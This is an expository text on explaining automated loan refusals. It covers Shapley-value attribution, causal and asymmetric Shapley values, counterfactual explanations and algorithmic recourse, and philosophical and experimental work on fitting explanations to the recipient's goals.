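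"We refused you because you are a high-risk applicant" has the same form, and it may seem convincing because of the same assumption. An applicant could easily suppose that the lender has discovered some underlying fact about them. If "high-risk" only means a score under 45, the sentence just restates the refusal. Asking what intervention would change the category, and how, reveals this repetition.

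The most serious challenge comes from requests for justification. A refused applicant may understand that the debt ratio lowered the score and still ask why the lender is entitled to count it. "Because people with heavy debts default more often" gives a reason for the policy. The causal theorist can reply that this reason explains the decision only if it helped to produce it, which is the test that people applied to the gophers' claws. The defaults help to explain the refusal if the lender chose the weight of −0.4 after studying its records of unpaid loans, but not if it copied the weight from a competitor and looked for a rationale later.

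That reply is convincing about explanation, but it does not answer the applicant's question, because even a complete list of the causes would not settle whether the lender ought to treat people this way. To challenge the decision, an applicant has to know what it depended on and then argue about whether it should have depended on those things.

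## Building causal explanations of a model's decision

Rerunning the lender's formula with changed figures finds the model-level causes of the refusal, but the applicant may be asking a different question. *Shapley Explanations*, a chapter of the University of Pennsylvania master's thesis *Revisiting Shapley Values* (2022), distinguishes what would happen if someone resubmitted the form with a higher income from what would happen if they actually earned more. The model alone can answer the question about the form. But someone who earns more may also pay off debts, so both of the formula's inputs would change.

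World-level questions therefore require some knowledge of how facts about people affect one another. Researchers usually record it in a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable. Suppose that, among this lender's applicants, each extra £1,000 of income lowers the debt ratio by 0.75 points:

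debt ratio = 60 − 0.75 × income + personal factor

The personal factor stands for everything else that affects someone's debts, and it averages zero. The equation predicts a debt ratio of 37.5% for a person on £30,000. The refused applicant's ratio is 40%, so their personal factor is 2.5.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three kinds and pictures them as the rungs of a ladder. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe the rungs as seeing, doing and imagining. Applied to the loan, they are:

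- *Association* (seeing): how often does the lender refuse people who earn £30,000?
- *Intervention* (doing): how would people who earn £30,000 score, on average, if their income rose to £36,500?
- *Counterfactual* (imagining): would this applicant have got the loan with an income of £36,500?

Records of past decisions are enough to answer the association question. The intervention question also requires the causal graph, because the records alone don't show whether higher incomes reduce debts or are only correlated with lower debts. If the equation above is right, these people's average debt ratio would fall to 32.6% and their average score would be 45.2, just over the threshold. The counterfactual question is about one person, so it requires the equation and this applicant's personal factor of 2.5. The applicant's debt ratio would have been 35.1% and their score 44.2, so the lender would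 still have refused them.

This difference disappears at the model level. The thesis chapter *Background* notes that the model alone is enough to answer both intervention and counterfactual questions about its output. Entering £36,500 and the same 40% debt ratio gives 42.25 for any applicant.

### Shapley values and the problem of missing inputs

Shapley values, the attributions that average an input's effect over every order of revealing the inputs, come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the inputs are the team and the output is the winnings:

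φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here φᵢ is the credit given to input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of the other inputs. The *value function* v(S) is the output that the method assigns when given only the inputs in S. The last bracket is how much that output changes when input i is added to those in S. The fraction before it is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, and each counts for half.

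Shapley values are popular partly because they are the only attributions with four attractive properties. The credits add up to the difference between this output and the average output. An input that never changes v gets no credit, and two inputs that always change v equally get equal credit. When two value functions are added, their credits add too.

These properties depend on v, however, and the formula does not settle what v should be. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so a method has to fill the gaps. Two definitions have divided researchers:

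- *Conditioning on observed inputs*: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- *Setting inputs*: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here E is an average, f is the model, X is the inputs of people in general, and x_S is this applicant's values for the inputs in S. Conditioning averages the model's output over people who happen to share those values. Setting, Pearl's "do", averages the output after an intervention gives people those values.

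At the model level, a program can do this by copying the applicant's known values into many other people's forms and leaving the rest of each form unchanged. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that, in a formula that adds up weighted inputs, each input's contribution is then its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For the refused applicant, this again gives −5 for income and −4 for debt.

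Conditioning can give a different answer when inputs are related. Suppose that the form also asks for the income on the applicant's last tax return, that everyone gives the same figure twice, and that the model ignores the tax return. The income term of the formula, 0.5 × income, is 20 for the average applicant and 15 for this one. The value function for this term is:

| Known inputs | Conditioning | Setting |
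|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 |
| Income | 15 | 15 |
| Tax return | 15 | 20 |
| Both | 15 | 15 |

Under conditioning, the tax return reveals the income, so whichever figure comes first lowers the average by five points and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each figure −2.5. When a program sets the inputs instead, changing the tax return has no effect on the output, so income gets −5 and the tax return gets 0.

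### The dispute over the value function

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used an example much like this one to argue that conditioning is a mistake. They separate the true facts about a person from the figures that go into the model. The figures cause the output, and anyone can change one figure without changing the others, however the facts are related. They were responding to SHAP, the best-known software for computing Shapley values, which defined the values by conditioning but approximated them by treating the inputs as independent. Janzing and colleagues thought that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and that researchers trying to approximate conditioning more closely were making SHAP worse.

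The argument against setting inputs one by one is that it can produce people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) gives an example from census data, where the method may combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. A model has seen nobody like this in training, so its output may be meaningless. In the loan example, the method would produce forms with two different incomes. The lender's formula can handle these, but a more complicated model might not. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Kjersti Aas and co-workers preferred conditioning for risk management because unrealistic inputs can lead to implausibly large attributions for closely related inputs.

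Fairness is used to argue both for conditioning on a model's inputs and for setting them. *Shapley Explanations* describes a removals company whose model hires people by gender alone. If gender and lifting capacity are correlated, conditioning gives some of the credit to lifting capacity and makes the model look less biased than it is. The chapter also describes a home-loan model that leaves out race but uses postcodes, which can act as a proxy for it. In that case, conditioning can reveal an influence of race that setting the model's inputs would miss. An auditor may want to know both which inputs a model uses and how its decisions vary between groups, so the two examples are compatible.

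Chen and colleagues argued that the choice depends on the use, and tested this on two problems, one of which was a model that predicted defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the average applicant's values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from setting inputs than when it came from conditioning. This is expected, because those Shapley values measure how the model's output changes when its inputs are changed, and the test does the same. The test shows which ranking is better for finding model-level causes, but not whether real borrowers could make the changes or what else would change if they did.

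In their other test, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditioning found more of the 40 genes than setting inputs did. Many genes are active together, and the model tended to use only one from each such group, so sharing the credit across the group helped to recover true causes that the model had left out. But when the researchers used a different kind of model, which spreads its weights over related genes, setting inputs also spread the credit, so the advantage of conditioning depended partly on the model.

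Researchers have not agreed on one definition since. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that the value function is often the most consequential choice in computing Shapley values, and recommends neither definition for every purpose. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that sets inputs but considers only realistic combinations of them. Meanwhile, recipients can get contradictory attributions for the same decision by the same model. In *We need to explain our explanations*, Pliatsika argues that an attribution is mathematically incomplete unless its intended use is defined and its technical assumptions are stated.

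For the refused applicant, the model-level version of setting inputs is clearly better than conditioning. Someone who read that the tax return had lowered their score by 2.5 points might try to have it amended, which would achieve nothing. But this version assumes that a change in income does not change debts, which Janzing and colleagues did not claim was true of the world.

### Attributions that follow causes in the world

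Causal Shapley values keep the "do" in the value function but apply it to people instead of forms. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed them so that an input could get credit for its effects on other inputs. In the loan example, setting the average applicant's income to £30,000 now also raises their debt ratio to 37.5%, which gives a score of 40. Setting only the debt ratio to 40% gives 44, because debts do not affect income in this causal graph. The two orders are then:

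- *Income first*: the score falls from 48 to 40 and then to 39, so income gets −8 and debt −1.
- *Debt first*: the score falls from 48 to 44 and then to 39, so debt gets −4 and income −5.

The average is −6.5 for income and −2.5 for debt. The method can also split the −6.5 into a direct effect of −5, through the income term of the formula, and an indirect effect of −1.5, through debt.

Asymmetric Shapley values use only some of the orders. Frye and colleagues dropped the rule that equally informative inputs must get equal credit, which lets a user put known causes before their effects. Only the order with income first then counts, so the debt ratio's −1 reflects how much worse this applicant's debts are than those of a typical person on £30,000.

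| Attribution of the refusal | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Setting inputs at model level | −5 | −4 |
| Causal Shapley values | −6.5 | −2.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values, income first | −8 | −1 |

Each of the three rows adds up to −9 and is correct under its own definition. The rows differ in how much of the effect of the applicant's debts they assign to the low income that led to those debts.

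Heskes and colleagues show what this can add, using a model that predicted bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Setting inputs at model level produced almost identical explanations for the two days, based on the temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values credited both the season and the temperature, so they explained the two days differently. Asymmetric Shapley values gave nearly all the credit to the season.

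The researchers found their explanations more natural and cited psychological theories about how people assign causes, but they did not test the explanations with users. They called for user studies to check whether causal Shapley values met people's needs.

Asymmetric Shapley values can help detect discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, averaged over many people, but the largest asymmetric one when they placed age, sex, race and native country before all other features in the ordering. Sex could affect the predictions through marital status, occupation and working hours. For university admissions, they reversed the order to test whether gender still mattered after accounting for the department people applied to.

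Heskes and colleagues also identified two weaknesses in asymmetric values. Frye and colleagues compute the values by conditioning, so they cannot always distinguish a cause from a correlation. The values can also change abruptly when someone adds an arrow that represents no effect to the causal graph. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated switches is on, and each switch is on half the time. When the output is 1, each switch gets a value of 1/4. If the user adds an arrow from the first switch to the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1/2.

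*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), one of several later variants, assigns credit to each arrow in a causal graph, then adds up the credit of the arrows that leave each variable. It also separates explaining a model's prediction from explaining the predicted outcome itself. For the lender, that is the difference between explaining why the applicant scored 39 and explaining why similar people fail to repay.

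*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) addresses the amount of computation that exact Shapley values require. An exact calculation considers every set of inputs, and 20 inputs form more than a million sets. Integrated gradients, an older attribution method, instead moves the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the model's responses along the way. The 2026 version follows causal paths through the graph. Its tests used random artificial graphs, which supplied the causal relations that a real lender would first have to establish.

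### From the nearest alternative to the cheapest action

An applicant who wants a loan may have little use for a division of blame. Counterfactual methods look directly for inputs that would have led to a different decision. The standard version, which Sandra Wachter and co-workers introduced in 2017, solves this problem:

minimise dist(x, x_F) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x_F)

Here x_F is the applicant's actual set of inputs, x is an alternative set, h is the decision, and dist measures the distance between the two sets. A program may also exclude implausible alternatives, such as those describing a person unlike anyone in the data.

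Which change the program recommends depends on how it measures distance. The refused applicant would be approved with either £12,000 more income or a debt ratio 15 points lower. A common approach divides each change by how much that input typically varies, then adds up the results, without accounting for which change the applicant would find easier. If incomes typically vary by £20,000 and debt ratios by five points, the income change has a distance of 0.6 and the debt change a distance of 3, so the program recommends more income. If they typically vary by £10,000 and 20 points, the distances are 1.2 and 0.75, and the program recommends a lower debt ratio.

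For some neural networks, a program can find exact model-level answers. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the fact that each unit in a ReLU network outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. For any pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a set of linear formulas, much like the lender's. To explain why the network made a decision, the method lists the conditions on the inputs that guarantee both this pattern and this decision, then removes the redundant ones. To explain why the network did not make another decision, the method searches neighbouring patterns for one in which it would.

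These explanations describe the actual network, whereas many earlier methods explained a simplified copy. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so searching all of them is rarely practical. The conditions are sufficient for the decision but not necessary, since the network may make the same decision under different patterns. Even an exact account of the network doesn't describe how people's incomes affect their debts.

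That gap matters when people act on the result. Carloni and colleagues observe that a "counterfactual explanation" in this field is just an input with a different output, which is not what Pearl means by a counterfactual. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, make a similar complaint and suggest "contrastive explanation" as a better name. They argue that such explanations tell people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Their alternative searches over actions:

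minimise cost(A) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x_F)

Here A is an action, such as earning more, and x_A is the set of inputs that the person would have after the action and all its downstream effects. The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. *Abduction* works out the applicant's personal factor from the known facts. It is 40 − (60 − 0.75 × 30) = 2.5.
2. *Action* sets the income to a new value, such as £37,500.
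3. *Prediction* works out everything that follows. The debt ratio becomes 60 − 0.75 × 37.5 + 2.5 = 34.375%, and the score becomes 40 + 18.75 − 13.75 = 45.

With the debt ratio held fixed, each extra £1,000 of income adds half a point to the score, so the applicant needs £12,000 more. If each extra £1,000 also lowers the debt ratio by 0.75 points, this adds another 0.3 points to the score, for a total of 0.8, and the applicant needs only £7,500. The usual counterfactual search, which holds the debt ratio fixed, would overestimate the required increase by £4,500.

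The recommended increase in income could also have been too small. If the better-paid job required a car, and buying one on credit raised the debt ratio by three points, an applicant who earned the recommended £12,000 more would score 43.8 and be refused again. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example from farming. Moving a rice paddy uphill also lowers its temperature, so a move that was expected to improve the yield may not.

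They used a German credit dataset to estimate how much effort their causal method could save applicants. For a 32-year-old man asking for $1,938, the nearest counterfactual was being six years older. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Across 50 people, the older approach recommended actions that took on average 39% more effort for one type of model and 65% more for another. They had already proved that the causal method never requires more effort if its causal model is right, so the percentages show only how much it could save in that case.

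A causal model also helps to decide what it is reasonable to ask for in a letter. Karimi and colleagues distinguish between what people cannot change, such as race, what they can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, and what they can change directly, such as a bank balance. They also note that an action need not cancel existing influences on the thing it changes. Someone who borrows from family to increase their savings can keep saving part of their salary, so the calculation should add the loan to the usual savings instead of fixing the balance at a new value.

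Later work has made these searches faster and more personal. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) builds on CARMA, a neural network that learns which inputs to change without needing examples of the best actions. It counts only the changes people make themselves as effort, not the effects that follow.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A counterfactual explanation and a rule make different causal claims. "With a debt ratio of 25% you would have got the loan" means that the applicant's actual debt ratio was *necessary* for the refusal, given their income. "We refuse everyone with an income under £10,000" means that such an income is *sufficient* for a refusal, whatever the person's debts. For causes that only sometimes make the difference, Pearl defined two probabilities:

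- *Probability of necessity*: P(Y(x′) = y′ | X = x, Y = y). Among cases that had both the cause and the outcome, this is how often the outcome would not have happened without the cause.
- *Probability of sufficiency*: P(Y(x) = y | X = x′, Y = y′). Among cases that had neither, this is how often the cause would have produced the outcome.

Here x means that the cause is present and x′ that it is absent, while y means that the outcome happens and y′ that it does not. Y(x) is the outcome that would have followed if the cause had been present.

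A lender might approve applicants with a debt ratio of 40% if they earn at least £42,000, and applicants with a ratio of 25% if they earn at least £30,000. The higher ratio would then cause a refusal only for people who earn at least £30,000 but less than £42,000. If 60 of 100 refused applicants with the higher ratio earn at least £30,000, those 60 would have got loans with the lower ratio, so the probability of necessity is 0.6. If 30 of 100 successful applicants with the lower ratio earn less than £42,000, those 30 would have been refused with the higher ratio, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.3.

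The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are useful to different people. A refused applicant wants causes that were necessary, because removing one of them changes the decision. An auditor who suspects that the lender refuses nearly everyone from some postcode wants to know whether the postcode is sufficient for refusal. A program can calculate both probabilities for a model by rerunning it with changed inputs. This isn't possible for causes in the world, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the cause, so even a good experiment usually only narrows the probabilities to a range.

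### When nobody knows the causal graph

The figure of £7,500 depends on the arrow from income to debt. The same data could have arisen if heavy debts made it harder to hold down a well-paid job, or if a hidden common cause, such as an illness, reduced people's incomes and forced them to borrow. In either case, earning £7,500 more would leave the applicant's debt ratio at 40% and their score at 42.75, and the lender would refuse again. If an illness explained the whole correlation, causal Shapley values would also return to −5 and −4.

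Some methods try to infer the graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses the PC algorithm, which decides where to place arrows by testing which variables remain correlated after controlling for others. *Causal SHAP* then adjusts the attributions for the strength of the causal paths. But several graphs often imply the same correlations. If the only variables are income and debt, no such test could determine which way the arrow points. A method that picks a direction anyway may base precise attributions on a guess.

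Even with the right arrows, a program must estimate the size of the effects. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) handles uncertainty about the equations probabilistically. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to uncertain graphs in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*. In their example, a mortgage applicant's savings may reduce debt, or debt may prevent saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder one, which changes both savings and debt, works under both. For the refused loan applicant, earning £12,000 more also works either way, giving 45 if debts stay the same and 48.6 if they fall.

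Li and colleagues tested two methods on simulated people, for whom they knew the true causal graph. The strict method recommends an action only if it works under every candidate graph, while the lenient method accepts one that works under at least 80% of them. With 20 variables and 1,000 people, the strict method found actions for 341 people, and the actions worked for 251 of them. The lenient method found actions for 436 people, but they worked for only 184. All 436 actions had passed the program's own checks, but the lenient method allowed an action to fail under up to four of the 20 candidate graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four.

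Strictness also has a drawback, because the method may find no action to recommend. In a partly simulated loan problem with four candidate graphs, the strict method found an action for 94% of applicants when they could change their savings directly. When they could not, it found one for 20% of applicants with four graphs and 2% with eight. In the last case, a lender that wanted to give only safe advice would have none for almost all applicants.

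Considering more causal graphs does not help if the true one is not among them. Li and colleagues, Karimi and colleagues and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* all assume that there are no hidden common causes, which is hard to believe of people's finances. The thesis chapter *Conclusion* questions whether machine learning was a good choice for the predictions if somebody can write down a complete causal model.

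A correct causal model can also go out of date. The recourse calculation assumed that the applicant's personal factor would still be 2.5 when they reapplied. If their rent went up and the factor rose to 6, an income of £37,500 would give a score of only 43.6. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) treats a person's unobserved circumstances before and after an action as related but not necessarily identical. It proposes learning from the records of people whom a lender has assessed both times. Unlike simulated applicants, these records could show whether the advice worked.

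The lender's model may change as well, particularly if many people follow its advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models how recommended actions change people's inputs and the real outcome, such as whether they repay, and looks for a decision rule that stays stable after people respond. It assumes the causal model is known and leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work.

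### Reading advice into an attribution

A faithful attribution can mislead an applicant who takes it as advice. Raising their income to the average adds five points, which is not enough for the loan, if their debt ratio stays at 40%. If their debts fall as the equation predicts, the same raise adds eight points, and the resulting score of 47 gets them the loan. If they need to borrow for a car to get the better job, it may add fewer than five. The attribution is the same in all three cases because it measures only what the formula does with the figures on the form.

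More careful wording can prevent some of this. "We would have approved an application with an income of £42,000 and the same debt ratio" is true of the model whatever the causal graph. "Earn £7,500 more and you will get the loan" is true only if the causal graph and equation are right, the applicant's personal factor does not change, and the lender keeps its formula. The thesis chapter *Discussion* accepts that sometimes no Shapley method can answer a recipient's question, for instance when the question is a world-level counterfactual and nobody can supply the causal information. The lender should then give the applicant the first kind of statement and make clear that it is not a forecast.

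## Fit to the recipient's goal: the theory and the experiments behind it

A lender can truthfully explain a loan refusal in many ways, and the explanation it should give depends partly on what the recipient wants to do next. An explanation fits the recipient's goal to the extent that it helps them achieve it. This criterion grew out of philosophers' work on why-questions and psychologists' work on conversation, and experiments have since tested whether people's judgements follow it.

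### What a why-question leaves unsaid

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. On this view, what counts as an answer depends on two things that the question usually leaves unstated and the context has to supply.

One is the contrast case, or contrast class where there are several alternatives. Van Fraassen's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?", may be about why Adam ate it and not someone else, or why he ate the apple and not something else. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* adds a third reading, why he ate it instead of throwing it away.

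The other is the relevance relation, the way an answer has to bear on the question. If someone asks why blood circulates, as opposed to not circulating, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both proper answers to the same contrast. Context has to settle whether the questioner wants a mechanism or a purpose.

Van Fraassen illustrates this with a story about a tower whose shadow spoils a terrace at teatime. The owner explains that he built the tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year, and that the height determines the shadow. A housemaid says instead that the owner had killed a woman he loved and vowed that a shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. In her account the shadow explains the height, which reverses the usual verdict about flagpoles. A defender of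 causal explanation can reply that the vow explains the height, since it came before the tower and led the owner to build it that high.

In an earlier chapter of the same book, *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, van Fraassen calls the word "explains" radically context-dependent. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that if nothing limits what counts as relevant, anything can explain anything. A lender could say that it refused an applicant because their surname has seven letters, and that surnames are relevant in its context. But if something does limit relevance, they argued, then explanatory power is an objective virtue of theories that goes beyond fitting the observable facts, which van Fraassen denied. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) also rejects the idea that context, by fixing an explanation's relevance relation and contrast, determines whether the explanation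 is true.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, keep much of van Fraassen's view while avoiding the first half of the dilemma. They discuss an example van Fraassen took from Norwood Russell Hanson, in which four people explain a death on the road. A doctor cites a haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake and a town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen thought that the relevance relation differed between these explanations. Harding and colleagues reply that the explanations differ only in which part of the same causal story they describe.

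The choice also depends more on the audience than on the speaker's profession. If the doctor had seen the crash and was testifying about whether the driver was distracted, talking about internal injuries would be unhelpful. On this account, the lender's answer about surnames fails in every context, because changing the surname would not change the decision.

### Explaining as part of a conversation

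Psychologists came to a similar view by studying how people talk. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that a causal question usually implies an unstated comparison. Someone who asks why the US dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 may want to know why it did not drop one on North Korea in 1951. A good answer would be that in 1945 the US did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies. That would be a poor answer for someone who wanted to know why the US used the bomb instead of invading.

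Hilton adds that explanations have to follow the rules the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for conversation. They should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. An applicant already knows that they earn £30,000. Repeating the figure is true and clear, but it is uninformative unless the applicant also learns that the lender counted it against them.

People adapt their explanations to what others know. *Attribution in conversational context* reports an experiment in which speakers explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the enquirer knew about it. People who watch closely how they come across to others did this no more than anyone else, and if anything less, although some earlier work had predicted they would do it most.

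### Three claims about goals

It is easy to run together three claims about how explanations depend on the recipient:

- *Different questions need different answers.* "Why refused instead of approved?" and "why refused this year and not last year?" concern the same refusal, but they have different contrast cases, so the same answer will not do for both.
- *The same question deserves different answers when people have different tasks.* Two applicants with identical figures may both ask "why refused instead of approved?" One plans to reapply and needs to know that a debt ratio of 25% would have been enough. The other suspects a clerical error and needs to know which figures the lender used.
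- *People rate an explanation more highly when it is useful for their task.* This is a claim about psychology. It could be true even if people were bad at recognising what would help them.

Van Fraassen's and Hilton's examples of contrast support the claim about different questions, which hardly anyone disputes. They give much less support to the claims about tasks. To test those claims, an experimenter has to change what people are trying to do while keeping the question and their knowledge the same.

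### The first experiment on contextual utility

Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, designed three experiments to isolate the effect of the recipient's task. They define *contextual utility* as how far an explanation supports the inferences that the task requires. Earlier studies had changed people's tasks along with something else. In one, people first learned how a system worked and later looked for faults in it. They gave different kinds of explanation in the second task, but by then they also knew more about the system.

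In the first experiment, 412 people read about 16 invented organisms and objects. One was the glenta, an ocean microorganism with light-seeking receptors that make it rise to the surface by day, where it replenishes its oxygen. Each participant saw one explanation of why a glenta rises and rated it from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). There were four kinds:

- *Category-based*: it is a glenta, and glentas do that.
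- *Mechanistic*: its light-seeking receptors make it rise.
- *Purpose-based*: rising helps it replenish its oxygen.
- *Circular*: some things can rise to the surface.

Four groups read the same facts and rated how good the explanations were, not how likely they were to be true. Three of the groups knew that after each rating they would have to predict whether a hidden organism or object had the same feature, such as rising by day. One group would learn only whether the hidden thing belonged to the same category, another only whether it had the same cause, such as the receptors, and the third only whether it had the same function, such as a need for oxygen. The fourth group made no predictions.

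| Task that participants expected | Category-based | Mechanistic | Purpose-based | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from category | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 | 2.04 |
| Predict from cause | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 | 1.85 |
| Predict from function | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 | 1.97 |
| No prediction | 3.04 | 6.76 | 7.22 | 1.63 |

Each kind of explanation except the circular one scored significantly higher under its matching task than it did on average under the other tasks. These effects were small. Partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside, was 0.024 for category-based explanations, 0.018 for mechanistic ones and 0.019 for purpose-based ones. It was 0.77 for the difference between the four kinds of explanation regardless of task.

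The task had only a limited effect on ratings. People who were about to make predictions from categories still rated category-based explanations more than three points below mechanistic ones. They also rated mechanistic explanations about as highly (7.46) as people who were about to make predictions from causes (7.44). Mechanistic explanations therefore received higher ratings with the matching task only in comparison with the function task and no task. One possible reason is that the category task raised ratings in general, including those of circular explanations.

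It is also unclear whether a matching task raises ratings or a mismatched one lowers them. Compared with no task, the function task raised ratings of purpose-based explanations by only 0.27 points, while the cause task lowered them by 0.65. Vasilyeva and colleagues found no consistent pattern in these comparisons across their experiments and drew no conclusion from them. They did find that the more people liked mechanistic explanations, the less they tended to like purpose-based ones, which suggests that the two compete.

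Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo had already published the first two experiments in 2015, in *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations*. That paper reports the same data, so it is not a replication. Its test results are identical, but it describes comparing the matching task with all three other groups, while the 2017 paper mentions only the two groups with other prediction tasks.

The 2015 description appears to be the right one. Recalculating the tests from the published means, assuming equal group sizes, gives results close to the reported ones only if the no-task group is included. Without that group, the matching task adds 0.45 points for category-based explanations, 0.39 for mechanistic ones and 0.57 for purpose-based ones. All three differences would probably still be significant, though the first two less clearly than the papers report.

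### Ruling out other reasons for the effect

A task might change ratings just by changing how people interpret the question. Someone who expects to sort things into categories may hear "why does it rise?" as "why does it rise when other creatures don't?" The second experiment tested this by stating the contrast in every question. One question was why an invented refrigerator gets colder when food is close to spoiling, as opposed to staying at the same temperature.

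The 496 participants also had a new kind of task, playing a museum assistant who had to work out how to group the exhibits, what produced their features, or what the features were for. Purpose-based explanations scored 7.52 when participants had to identify functions, compared with 7.23 and 6.90 under the other two tasks. Mechanistic explanations scored 7.29 when participants had to identify causes, 7.38 when they had to group exhibits, and 6.19 when they had to identify functions. By the same method of comparison, purpose-based and mechanistic explanations again scored significantly higher under the matching task, but category-based explanations did not.

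So the task matters even when the contrast case stays the same. This is the best evidence that fit to a goal involves more than answering the right question. But the effects were about half as large as before, with partial eta squared around 0.01. The researchers excluded another 317 people, almost two in five of those who took part, for failing a memory check, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than most people who open a letter from a lender.

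The third experiment, with 246 people, tested two more explanations of the effect. A task may just draw attention to causes or functions, and people may favour whatever they have been thinking about. Or they may guess what the experimenters want.

The researchers used two games to separate usefulness from attention. In a guessing game, participants chose to learn either the cause or the function of a hidden object before guessing whether it had some feature. They then saw how often people had guessed correctly after each choice. For some participants, learning the cause led to a correct guess over 90% of the time and learning the function less than 60%, and for others it was the reverse. In a shopping game, participants chose the product feature that was harder, or easier, to remember. This drew their attention to causes or functions without making either useful for a prediction.

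Mechanistic explanations scored 7.97 among people who had learned that causes were useful and 6.78 among those who had learned that functions were, a larger difference than in the earlier experiments. Purpose-based explanations did not benefit, scoring 6.13 when functions were useful and 5.95 when causes were, both well below the 7.17 they received from people who had played no game. The shopping game made almost no difference to either kind of explanation, although it had directed attention more strongly than the guessing game.

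This makes attention an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it is weaker than it looks. Of the two games, only the guessing game had a significant effect, though the difference between the two effects was marginal (p = 0.098), as Vasilyeva and colleagues acknowledge. People who had learned that causes were useful also gave higher ratings to category-based explanations, which the game gave them no reason to value. The evidence that participants were not responding to guesses about the experimenters' aims is stronger. At the end, participants rated the plausibility of seven possible aims, and those who found the true one plausible did not rate the explanations differently.

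An earlier study by Seth Chin-Parker and Alexandra Bradner found that context changed which explanations participants produced but not how they rated explanations. Vasilyeva and colleagues point out that those participants had to explain what they had just seen in a video clip, without being asked a specific why-question, and rated explanations only after producing their own. Either difference could have hidden a small effect on ratings.

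The three experiments show that people's tasks slightly influence how they rate explanations, most consistently mechanistic ones. They do not show that the highly rated explanations helped anyone. The researchers used the prediction tasks to remind participants of their goals, not to compare explanations, and the explanations could hardly have improved the predictions because they only repeated facts that everyone had read. The claim that people with different tasks should get different answers therefore needs evidence beyond these ratings of perceived quality.

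### Whether fit to goals makes quality subjective

If a good explanation is one that suits the recipient's goal, the same explanation can be good for one person and bad for another. This seems to make quality a matter of taste, and it might even let the lender call any explanation good as long as someone was happy with it.

Whether something counts as an explanation does seem to depend partly on whether people can understand it. Lombrozo's *Explanation* describes experiments by Jonathan Waskan and co-workers about a fictional scientist's model of gamma-ray bursts. Participants were more willing to call the model an explanation when someone could understand it than when it was too complex for anyone to understand, or when people might only understand it one day. In a follow-up, people read an article about the model that never called it an explanation, and were then asked whether the article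 had contained a sentence that did. Over 80% wrongly remembered such a sentence when the model was intelligible, compared with about 50% when it was not. Practising scientists showed the same pattern, with fewer errors.

The quality of an explanation can depend on the recipient's goal without depending on their opinion, because we can test whether the explanation helps them reach that goal. For example, a lender could give one group of refused applicants the attributions of −5 for income and −4 for debt, and tell another group that a debt ratio of 25% would have been enough for approval. It could then ask both groups which of several new applications with an income of £30,000 would succeed. The group that answered more accurately would have the better explanation for planning a new application, even if they liked it less.

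Lombrozo makes this argument in general terms. If explanations serve a function, such as supporting predictions, researchers can ask which explanation would serve it best and compare that with people's judgements. On this view, the same question can deserve different answers, because the explanation that best supports one task may do little for another.

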